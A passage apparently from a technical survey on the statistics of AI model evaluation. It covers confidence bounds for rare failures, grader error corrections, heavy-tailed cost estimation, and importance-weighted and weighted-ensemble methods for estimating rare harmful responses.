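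| Highest failure rate assumed possible on any prompt | 95% bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| 100% (no assumption) | 2.95% |
| 50% | 1.48% |
| 10% | 0.45% |
| Same rate on every prompt | 0.30% |

The 0.30% bound also holds, with no assumption about concentration, if the claim covers only those 100 prompts. The probability of seeing no failures is then the product of (1 − ρ)^10 over the 100 prompts. For a given average failure rate, that product is largest when all the prompts have the same rate, so it is at most (1 − p)^1000, where p is now the average over the list.

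When some responses fail, p can be bounded simply by counting prompts instead of responses. The share of prompts on which at least one of ten responses fails is at least the average failure rate, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on p. If two of the 100 prompts produce one failure each, the observed rate is 0.2% and the upper bound is 6.2%. This bound is conservative because it treats a prompt that failed once in ten tries as if it always failed.

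### The normal approximation in small evaluations

Most published error bars rely on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate in small evaluations. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated coverage.

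The 2.5-point gap is an average over success rates that are mostly far from 0 and 1. Safety evaluations often measure rates near 0, where the gap is much larger. If the true failure rate is 1% and the evaluator draws 100 responses, 37% of such samples contain no failure. The interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 63%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The first is the Wilson interval, which also starts from a normal approximation but uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample contains no failures. The second is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. Both had close to the stated coverage in the simulations, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

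This comparison favors the Bayesian interval because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions and some fixed success rates, the Bayesian intervals could be too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal approximation.

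A confidence bound has to reach its stated coverage for every p, though, and neither alternative does. At a failure rate of 0.017%, the 95% Wilson interval from 1,000 draws covers the true rate only about 84% of the time, because even a single failure pushes its lower limit above the true rate. For rare failures, its upper limit is about the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit, so either works for someone who only needs an upper bound. If a model never fails, the Bayesian interval always excludes its true rate of zero. After 1,000 draws without a failure, for example, the interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%. Reporting only the upper limit avoids this problem.

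Accurate intervals are harder to get when questions come in clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated such questions, the clustered standard errors from the previous section also gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to the stated coverage at every sample size, and it again had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data.

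Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which Fisher's test does not. With separate uniform priors, AISI's results of 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 give a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. This is consistent with a Fisher probability of 0.37, because the data favor the newer checkpoint but would not be surprising if the two were equally good.

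### Looking at the results early

All the intervals so far assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, evaluators watch results come in and may stop when the results look good and continue otherwise.

Suppose an evaluator needs to show that the failure rate is below 1%. With no failures, the one-sided bound drops below 1% after 299 draws. If a failure has occurred by then, the evaluator keeps drawing, because the bound is also below 1% with one failure in 473 draws, two in 628, three in 773, four in 913 or five in 1,049. Each check alone would wrongly pass a model with a true rate of 1% at most 5% of the time. But the evaluator passes the model if any check succeeds, which happens about 13% of the time. With no limit on the number of draws, the chance is 100%, because random fluctuations in the observed rate will eventually take the bound below the true rate.

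The simplest fix is to plan the checks and divide the 5% among them. With six checks, each gets 0.83%, and the bound after a clean sample rises from 3/n to about 4.8/n. A confidence sequence gives a bound after every draw, and with probability at least 95% all of those bounds are correct at once, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason.

An evaluator can construct a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the outcome of each draw, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were p. If p is the true failure rate, no betting strategy changes her expected wealth, and Jean Ville showed in 1939 that her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator repeats this calculation for every candidate p and rules out the values for which the gambler has reached $20. The chance of ever ruling out the true rate is therefore at most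 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

If the gambler bets everything on "no failure" at each draw, her wealth after n draws without a failure is 1/(1 − p)^n. It reaches 20 when (1 − p)^n is 0.05, which is the equation behind the rule of three. The 3/n bound is therefore safe under continuous monitoring until the first failure. At that point the gambler loses everything, and the bound keeps its last value. The false passes in the example came from computing new fixed-n bounds after a failure.

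To keep learning after a failure, the gambler can put half of her money on this strategy and spread the other half evenly over all possible failure rates. The second half is then worth ½ / ((n + 1) · P(K)), where P(K) is the binomial probability of seeing K failures in n draws at failure rate p. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the combined strategy gives an upper bound of 0.37%. After three failures in 1,000 draws, it gives 1.7%, compared with 0.77% for a one-sided bound with the sample size fixed at 1,000. Allowing her to stop at any time therefore raises the bound only slightly when the sample contains no failures, but considerably when it contains some.

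### When the grader makes mistakes

The count K is the number of responses that the grader flags, which may differ from the number that actually fail. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags. The rate of flags is then

r = s·p + f·(1 − p).

A small false-positive rate can hide a rare failure. Suppose a grader flags 90% of failures and 1% of acceptable responses. If a model fails on 0.01% of responses, the grader flags 1.009% of them, compared with 1.000% for a model that never fails. Even if the evaluator knew the false-positive rate exactly, it would take nearly 5 million responses for that difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the false-positive rate too. If people check 1,000 acceptable responses and find that the grader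 flagged ten of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.48% to 1.8%, which is more than 100 times as wide as the failure rate.

If s and f are known and s is larger than f, the evaluator can solve the equation for p:

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction is linear in r, so substituting the observed flag rate gives an unbiased estimate of p. With 30 flags in 1,000 responses, s = 90% and f = 1%, the estimate is 2.2%. Applying the correction to the Clopper–Pearson interval for r gives an interval of 1.2% to 3.7% for p. With only five flags, the estimate would be −0.6%, which is impossible for a failure rate, but raising negative estimates to zero would make the estimates too high on average.

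The evaluator usually knows only a range for each error rate. Suppose the sensitivity is between 80% and 100%, the false-positive rate is between 0 and 2%, and the true flag rate is exactly 3%. Then p could be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.75%. Sampling more responses won't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into the estimation, and one version lets the judge's accuracy vary across kinds of output. It notes that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply heuristic corrections.

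Having people read every flagged response removes the false positives, and when failures are rare there are few flags to read. The confirmed failures give a valid lower bound on p whatever the grader's sensitivity is. An upper bound must also account for the failures the grader missed. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no failures, up to 0.30% of the unflagged responses could still be failures. Without some assumption about sensitivity, that figure depends on how many unflagged responses people read, not on how many the grader processed.

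A grader's error rate can also differ from model to model, which can distort a ranking. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) created several fictitious models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They then ranked Claude and the fictitious models using the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, as the answer key. The ranking came out reversed, because a model that corrects an error it shares with GPT-4 loses a point.

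A judge's estimates can be wrong even when it agrees closely with human labels. A judge that agrees with the correct score on 99% of responses can still misestimate a model's average score by one percentage point in either direction, so two models would have to differ by more than two points for their order to be certain. If the failure rate is 0.01%, a one-point error is 100 times the rate being measured, which makes the judge's raw count useless.

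### How many human labels a model judge can save

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge labels, without assuming anything about the judge's errors. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over N responses that no person has read. On a separate random sample of n responses with both kinds of label, the evaluator computes the average difference between the human and the judge scores, and adds it to the first average. The judge's bias cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its variance is

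Var(judge score)/N + Var(human score − judge score)/n.

With a very large N, the first term approaches zero, and the second is small if the judge rarely disagrees with people. But the method can also increase the standard error. If the failure rate is again 0.01%, the judge has a 1% false-positive rate, and people label 1,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points with the human labels alone. Adding the judge's scores raises it to about 0.3 points, because the false positives add noise. Giving the judge's scores a lower weight fixes this, and with the best weight the variance is never higher than with human labels alone.

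Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the scores are pass or fail, no unbiased method that draws its human-labelled sample uniformly at random can do better than this one with the best weight. The judge makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's and the human scores. They also show that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, even unlimited judge labels can at most double the effective number of human labels.

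In a safety test, the limit of ½ on ρ² comes from the judge's false alarms. If the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, so at most half of its flags are real failures. As long as flagged responses are more likely than average to be failures, ρ² can't exceed the share of flags that are real. The table shows what this means for a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses.

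| True failure rate | Share of flags that are real failures | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 5.0 labels |
| 1% | 48% | 1.7 labels |
| 0.1% | 8% | 1.08 labels |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.01 labels |

This judge is very useful when a model fails often but almost worthless in this role when failures are rare, even though it is right about 99% of the time in every row.

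In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was usually below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

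Dorner and colleagues point out exceptions to this limit. A judge can save more human labels if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since the judge may then make fewer mistakes than the model. More sophisticated sampling can also help, because the theorem only covers human labels on a uniform random sample. In the last row of the table, a flagged response is about 90 times as likely to be a failure as a randomly chosen one, so people who read flagged responses will find far more failures per hour. They will still need a random sample of the unflagged responses to bound how many failures the judge missed.

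## Averages and quantiles of scores with no upper limit

A pass/fail score is either 0 or 1, so one response can't change the average of a large sample by much. Cost, run time and damage have no upper limit. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which developers used coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61 and the average session cost $9.70. One session in a hundred cost $178 or more, so the most expensive 1% accounted for at least 18% of the total cost. Only 4% of the agents' tool calls (commands and file operations) took longer than a minute, but they took up 85% of all tool-call time.

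Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that even on the same programming task, one run of an agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another.

### Why no sample can bound the average

Suppose an agent's runs cost $10 on average. Now suppose one run in 100,000, at random, also causes a loss of $100,000,000. This adds 0.00001 × $100,000,000 = $1,000 to the average. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) of containing no such loss, so the evaluator almost always sees an average near $10.

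The sample mean is still unbiased, because about 1% of samples contain a loss, which raises their mean by $100,000 and so adds $1,000 to the average over all samples. The true standard error is about $10,000, but in 99% of samples the evaluator estimates it from ordinary runs alone, so the usual error bars don't reflect the possible loss.

No other method avoids the problem. The statisticians Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* for any family of distributions that meets three conditions:

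- Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
- Every mixture of two distributions in the family is also in the family.

Consequently, if a confidence interval for the mean is certain to be finite under even one distribution in the family, its guaranteed coverage over the whole family is zero (Romano and Wolf, 2000, *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*).

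The proof generalises the example. Let F be a distribution with mean m, and let m′ be any other number. For a small probability e, the second condition supplies a distribution G with mean m + (m′ − m)/e. By the third condition, the mixture (1 − e)F + eG is also in the family, and its mean is

(1 − e)m + e·(m + (m′ − m)/e) = m′.

All n draws from the mixture come from F with probability (1 − e)^n. A valid 95% interval contains m′ in at least 95% of samples from the mixture, so it must contain m′ in samples from F with probability at least 0.95 − [1 − (1 − e)^n]. The term in brackets approaches 0 as e shrinks, and we can make e as small as we like.

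So for any number m′, however large, a valid 95% interval contains m′ with probability at least 95%, even though the data come from F. An interval that is always finite can't do this, because its chance of reaching m′ falls to zero as m′ grows. A valid interval must extend to infinity at least 95% of the time.

The theorem still holds if the evaluator uses the data to decide when to stop sampling, as long as the sampling is certain to stop eventually (Chen 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). The evaluator would need to know an upper bound on the variance, not just that it is finite. Romano and Wolf point out that the theorem holds even if every distribution in the family has finite moments of all orders (averages of the score's square, cube and so on).

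### Lower bounds when scores can't be negative

Costs and run times are never negative, so the second condition fails for them. Rare, enormous costs can still raise the average without limit, so no informative upper bound exists. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), which concerns checking computer systems by simulation, gives a short argument for this. An event with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the mean, and a sample that misses the event puts no limit on v. A lower bound is possible, because a rare event could pull the average far down only if its score were hugely negative.

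An evaluator can get a lower bound on the true average by truncating the scores, which means choosing a level c in advance and replacing every higher score with c. The truncated scores lie between 0 and c, and their average can't exceed the true average, so any valid lower bound on the truncated average is also valid for the true one.

A cruder version counts only the runs that cost at least c. The average cost is at least c times the probability of such a run. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs cost $1 each and ten cost $1,000 each, for an average of $10.99. With c = $1,000, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for ten runs in 1,000 is 0.54%, so the average cost is at least $5.40 with 95% confidence. With c = $100, the same data show only that it is at least $0.54.

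The betting method from the previous section removes the need to choose c. To test whether the average cost is at most m, the gambler stakes a fraction t of her money on each run, and a run that costs x multiplies her money by 1 − t + t·x/m. As before, the evaluator rules out m if the gambler turns $1 into $20 or more. Zhu and Duchi (2026) prove in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that the chance of wrongly ruling out the true average is at most 5% even if the evaluator picks the most profitable t after seeing all the costs. Other statisticians had conjectured this in 2003. In the example, this method rules out any average below about $5.12.

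To get an upper bound, the gambler would have to bet that costs are low, and she would lose money on every expensive run. Because costs have no limit, even a tiny bet could lose more than she has.

The variance has the same asymmetry. Half the squared difference between two scores is never negative, and its expected value is the variance. Splitting 1,000 runs into 500 separate pairs therefore gives 500 non-negative estimates of the variance. Suppose the evaluator decided beforehand to count the pairs that differ by at least $900, and the ten expensive runs fall in ten different pairs. Each of those pairs contributes at least 900²/2 = 405,000, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for their share is 1.09%. The variance is then at least 4,400, and the standard deviation at least $66, compared with $99 in the sample. No upper bound exists, because a rare, extreme score can raise the variance without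 limit. Chen's notes list the variance among the properties that have no upper bound, along with the gap between the mean and the median, and the highest possible score.

### Quantiles

The median has no unbiased estimator, by the degree theorem, but we can compute a valid confidence interval for it whatever the distribution. The same is true of other quantiles, such as the 95th percentile, which is the lowest value with at least 95% of scores at or below it. A loss that occurs once in 100,000 runs affects only 0.001% of them, so it barely moves the percentiles below it, whether it is $1,000 or $100,000,000.

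The bounds come from sorting the sample. The largest of n draws is below the 95th percentile only if every draw is, which has probability at most 0.95^n. For n = 59 this is 4.8%, so the largest of 59 draws is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the 99th percentile requires 299 draws and the 99.9th requires 2,995.

The largest draw can be far above the percentile it bounds. With more draws, the evaluator can use a lower draw as the bound. For example, the second largest of 93 draws is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. If there are no ties, each draw is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the number of draws below the median has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. With 100 draws, the interval from the 40th smallest to the 61st smallest contains the median at least 96% of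 the time.

A quantile bound doesn't limit losses beyond the quantile. If the most expensive of 2,995 runs cost $178, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs cost more than that. If 0.1% of runs do, they add $0.20 to the average cost at $200 each, but $1,000 at $1,000,000 each. Reporting the average of the worst 1% of losses has the same problem, because it is also a mean of scores with no upper limit.

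### A known range

If scores must lie between 0 and a known limit C, the average has a finite confidence interval. The oldest standard one comes from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. With n scores, the 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus about 1.36·C/√n. The interval allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are C, so it is very wide when most scores are small.

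An empirical Bernstein interval uses the sample variance instead and includes an extra margin for the error in estimating it. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, give the half-width of one such interval for scores between 0 and 1. With sample standard deviation s and an error probability of α, it is

s·√(2·log(4/α)/n) + 7·log(4/α)/(3(n − 1)).

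Betting also gives an upper limit once the range is known. If no run can cost more than $1,000, then $1,000 minus the cost is never negative, and a lower limit on its average gives an upper limit on the average cost. The table shows each method's result for the earlier 1,000 runs, of which 990 cost $1 and ten cost $1,000, under the same $1,000 maximum. The betting interval uses the best stake in hindsight, as Zhu and Duchi do, and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

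| Method | 95% interval for the average cost |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | $0 to $53.94 |
| Empirical Bernstein | $0 to $30.53 |
| Betting | $4.68 to $22.07 |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | $4.83 to $17.15 |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed a more flexible version in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, where the gambler can change her stake after every score and the evaluator can stop at any time. Shekhar and Ramdas proved that with suitable bets and large samples, the fixed-sample version of this interval is no wider than the interval Bernstein's inequality gives when the true variance is known. At 95% confidence, that Bernstein interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the normal interval.

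The normal interval is the narrowest in the table, but it can miss the true mean far more than 5% of the time, as it can with rare failures.

Knowing the range helps little when the range is very large. Suppose that all 1,000 sampled runs cost $1, but a run could cost up to $1,000,000. If about 0.3% of all runs cost $1,000,000, a sample of 1,000 would still miss them 5% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the average is therefore about $3,000, and no valid method can do much better.

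### Capping the score

Evaluators can often give a score a known range by stopping every run that reaches a set budget, as AISI did in its simulated network attacks. If the same limit applies in deployment, a bound on average resource use in the test is also a claim about resource use in deployment. If the limit applies only in the test, the measured use is truncated and gives a lower bound on use in deployment.

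Changing the scoring rule can have the same effect. Log loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) multiplies the model's probabilities by 1 − α and spreads the remaining α evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α). With 100,000 tokens and α = 1%, this limit is about 23 bits, and the change adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) assumes that every score lies between 0 and 1, and notes that log loss usually needs a similar adjustment. The resulting guarantee covers the adjusted predictions, not the original ones.

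Capping works much less well when the score measures damage. An evaluator can count every loss above $1,000,000 as $1,000,000, but actual losses can be larger, and the largest ones may be the reason for the evaluation.

### A known bound on the variance

An evaluator who knows that the standard deviation is at most σ can still compute a finite confidence interval for the average of scores with no upper limit. By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of n sampled scores is within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, this margin is 4.5·σ/√n. In the example with rare losses of $100,000,000, the true σ is about $316,000, so an evaluator who knew it would report a margin of about $45,000 after 1,000 runs, far more than the missing $1,000.

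Chebyshev's margin grows quickly as δ shrinks. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) describe a remedy, the median of means, in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. The evaluator splits the n scores into k equal blocks, averages each block, and reports the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√(n/k) of the true mean with probability at least ¾. The median can be further away only if at least half of the block averages are, which happens with probability at most e^(−k/8). Setting k to about 8·log(1/δ) gives a margin of σ·√(32·log(1/δ)/n).

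| Chance of error, δ | Margin for the sample mean | Margin for the median of means |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5·σ/√n | 9.8·σ/√n |
| 0.1% | 32·σ/√n | 15·σ/√n |
| 0.0001% | 1,000·σ/√n | 21·σ/√n |

With these constants, the median of means gives a smaller margin only when δ is below about 0.6%. It is also generally biased, and it tends to be too low when scores are usually low and occasionally enormous, because most blocks then contain no enormous score. An evaluator who needs very high confidence may still prefer it to the unbiased sample mean. No estimator can achieve a much smaller margin for every distribution with standard deviation σ. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, for any estimator, there is such a distribution under which the error exceeds σ·√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ.

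The method also works when the variance is infinite, if the evaluator can bound a lower moment. With a bound on the average of |score − mean|^1.5, for example, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many draws instead of four. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) points out that the evaluator can compute the median of means without the moment bound. The evaluator needs the bound only to calculate how far off the estimate could be.

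### Whether the sample can check the assumption

A sample can refute a bound on the range or the variance but can't confirm one. One run that costs $1,200 disproves a supposed limit of $1,000, and the lower limit of $66 on the standard deviation rules out an assumed maximum of $50. But no sample can show that the standard deviation is below $5,000 or any other number, because the variance has no upper bound. After 1,000 runs under $1,000, the evaluator can say only that at most 0.3% of runs reach that amount.

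The evaluator therefore has to justify an assumed upper limit from how the system works. If the software stops every run at a million tokens and the provider charges a fixed price per token, the evaluator can calculate the maximum token cost without any sampling, and can check it by inspecting the code that stops the runs and the provider's price list. A limit on damage is harder to justify because it depends on what the agent can do, such as spend money or delete data that has no backup.

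## Failures too rare to appear in ordinary sampling

By the rule of three, plain sampling takes about 3 million responses with no failures to certify a failure rate below one in a million. An evaluator with more access to the model may learn more from fewer responses. If the software reports every token's probability, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in any response to get its exact probability, even if that response would almost never appear in a sample. Evaluators with full access can also alter the model so that failures become common, then correct the estimated failure rate for the change.

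Two papers began research on this problem in language models. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) drew random inputs and estimated how often a small model would rank a particular rare token as the most probable next token. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of a bad response to each of many queries, then used the highest estimates to forecast the worst risk among the much larger number of queries a model receives in use. Such forecasts assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, much as the Beta forecasts of pass@k do. Nazeri and colleagues point out that neither paper gives a guarantee for its estimates.

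### Importance weighting

Suppose that a model answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability 0.0001. The evaluator also has a second model, the proposal, that answers the same prompt harmfully half of the time. For simplicity, assume that the proposal gives every harmful response 5,000 times the probability that the original model gives it. The evaluator then takes four steps:

1. Draw a response from the proposal.
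2. Compute the response's probability under each model.
3. Record 0 if the response is harmless. If it is harmful, record its weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Repeat many times and average the records.

Here every harmful response has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Half the draws are harmful, so the records average 0.0001, which is the original model's failure rate.

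The method also works when the weights differ. Write P(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities of response x under the original model and the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The expected record is

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) = Σ P(x) · h(x),

and the right-hand side is the original model's failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased if Q(x) is above zero for every harmful response that the original model can give. Angell and colleagues require this for harmless responses too, but those count as 0 either way.

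In the example, 100 draws give a standard error of 0.00001, a tenth of the failure rate. Plain sampling would need about a million responses for the same precision.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would be enough to determine it. But building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate. Real proposals have uneven weights, and the weights become more uneven for long responses because each weight is a product of per-token probability ratios. If the original model gave each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal did, the weight would be 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

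### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose that the same model has two kinds of harmful response, and that the proposal makes only one of them common.

| Kind of harmful response | Probability under the original model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 0.00008 |
| B | 0.00006 | 0.000001 | 60 |

The estimate is still unbiased, since 0.5 × 0.00008 + 0.000001 × 60 = 0.0001. But 99.9% of evaluations with 1,000 draws contain no response of kind B and give estimates close to 0.00004, with an apparent standard error of about 0.0000013. The true rate is more than 40 of these standard errors higher. The other 0.1% of evaluations give estimates of about 0.06 or more, at least 600 times too high, which bring the average up to the true rate. If the proposal never produced kind B at all, the estimate would average 0.00004, and the error could not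 be detected from the data.

A lower confidence bound is still possible. The records are never negative, so the lower bounds from the previous section apply however large the weights are. Failures that the proposal misses can only reduce the average record, which makes the lower bound more conservative but still valid.

For an upper bound, the evaluator must know that the proposal can produce every failure, and must know a number M that no harmful response's weight exceeds. The records then lie between 0 and M, so the methods for scores with a known range apply. The sample can't supply M, because the proposal rarely produces the responses with the largest weights.

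Even when M is known, sampling from the proposal may not give a tighter upper bound than plain sampling. If n draws from the proposal contain no failure, the proposal's failure rate is at most about 3/n, and the original model's is at most M times that, or 3M/n. Plain sampling with n draws and no failure gives a bound of about 3/n, so the proposal improves the bound only if M is below 1, which means that it makes every possible harmful response more likely than the original model does.

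Drawing some of the responses from the original model can guarantee a limit on the weights. If a random 10% of draws come from it, and the evaluator computes Q from the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. But failures that the proposal misses can appear only in that 10%, so the upper bound after n draws without a failure is 30/n, ten times higher than with plain sampling.

### A test on harmful requests

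Angell and colleagues used altered copies of their five models as proposals. They kept each proposal close to the original by mixing the altered and original models' probabilities at each token in the opening of the response, then using the original model alone for the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the original, so they cancel out of the weight. Mixing guarantees coverage, but its limit on the weight is very loose. With equal shares, the limit doubles with each token before the switch.

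Angell and colleagues took 1,000 importance-weighted draws for each of 313 harmful requests, and most of the resulting estimates closely matched those from 10,000 plain responses. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and they could estimate rates around 0.0001 from 500 draws. They also tested two models on 20 prompts that invite flattery and 20 that invite invented facts. Importance weighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

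The comparison with plain sampling is weakest for the rarest failures. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.048% to 0.18%, and one gives 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which plain sampling found no harmful response, which was 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. One of their estimates for Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, which no feasible plain sample could confirm.

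Small changes in wording also sometimes changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For the request estimated at 5 in a trillion, the worst rewrite was estimated at 0.15%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

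They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they appear to have split the rewrites at random instead of keeping all rewrites of a request together. Most of the queries in the 70% would then have been new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set, which makes the test easier than predicting risk on new requests.

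### Weighted ensembles

Another approach draws every token from the original model but devotes more sampling to responses that seem likely to become harmful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted this approach from physical simulations.

For example, an evaluator starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few tokens. Two of the partial responses look as if they might turn harmful, and 98 do not. The evaluator replaces all 100 with 50 random copies from each group and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies. Each copy from the first group then has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each copy from the second has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The model continues all 100 responses, and the evaluator regroups them at regular intervals. The final estimate is the total weight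 of the harmful responses.

Copying doesn't change the expected total weight of any partial response, so the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it continued one story in a toxic way. About a million responses drawn by plain sampling gave a reference rate of 12.4 toxic continuations per million. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 responses per run. In the table, the row for plain sampling is calculated from the binomial formula, and the efficiency of importance weighting from the spread of its estimates.

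| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 12.4 | 29 | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 12.9 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 18.6 | 48 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70 | 0.2 |
| Importance weighting (Angell and colleagues' method) | 16.7 | 37 | 0.6 |

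The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the response, needed about half as many responses as plain sampling. Its estimate still had a standard deviation larger than the rate being estimated, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The other two groupings in the table were worse than plain sampling.

The table doesn't show which method's average is most accurate. The standard error is about 3 per million for the best weighted ensemble's average and about 6 per million for the importance-weighted average. The reference rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 13 toxic responses. Importance weighting did much worse here than in Angell and colleagues' own tests, but a competing team ran this comparison on a different task.

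In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and did five runs of 1,024 responses each. Three of the requests had failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The weighted ensemble's estimates of these rates varied by 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07 percentage points, while plain sampling with 1,024 responses would vary by about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 points. This suggests an improvement only for the rarest failure.

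Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. They then reused their old samples to estimate the new rate. Importance weighting gave 121 per million, because its proposal distribution rarely produced the milder responses that now counted as toxic. The weighted ensembles gave between 285 and 330.

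Liu and colleagues prove that the error is approximately normal for very large ensembles, but they give no bound for a finite one. Responses in one run share copied openings, so they aren't independent draws. An evaluator could repeat the whole run and treat each run's estimate as one draw. Because every estimate lies between 0 and 1, these estimates give valid bounds, but an upper bound based only on that range would be at least 7% after 40 runs.

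### Scoring rare-event estimates

Researchers who compare these methods need a way to measure error when true rates range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10^−18. Error on a logarithmic scale weights every order of magnitude equally, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many methods return when they find no failures.

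Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true rate p and an estimate u, the penalty is

p^(α − 2) · ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from p to u.

The penalty is zero only when the estimate is exact. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when u is 0, and the factor in front makes the penalty for an error of a given ratio about the same at every rate. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for underestimating than for overestimating. When ε is negligible and α is 1.5, the penalty is 2.96 for both an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low. At α = 2, the penalty is 1.40 for the high estimate and 6.70 for the low one.

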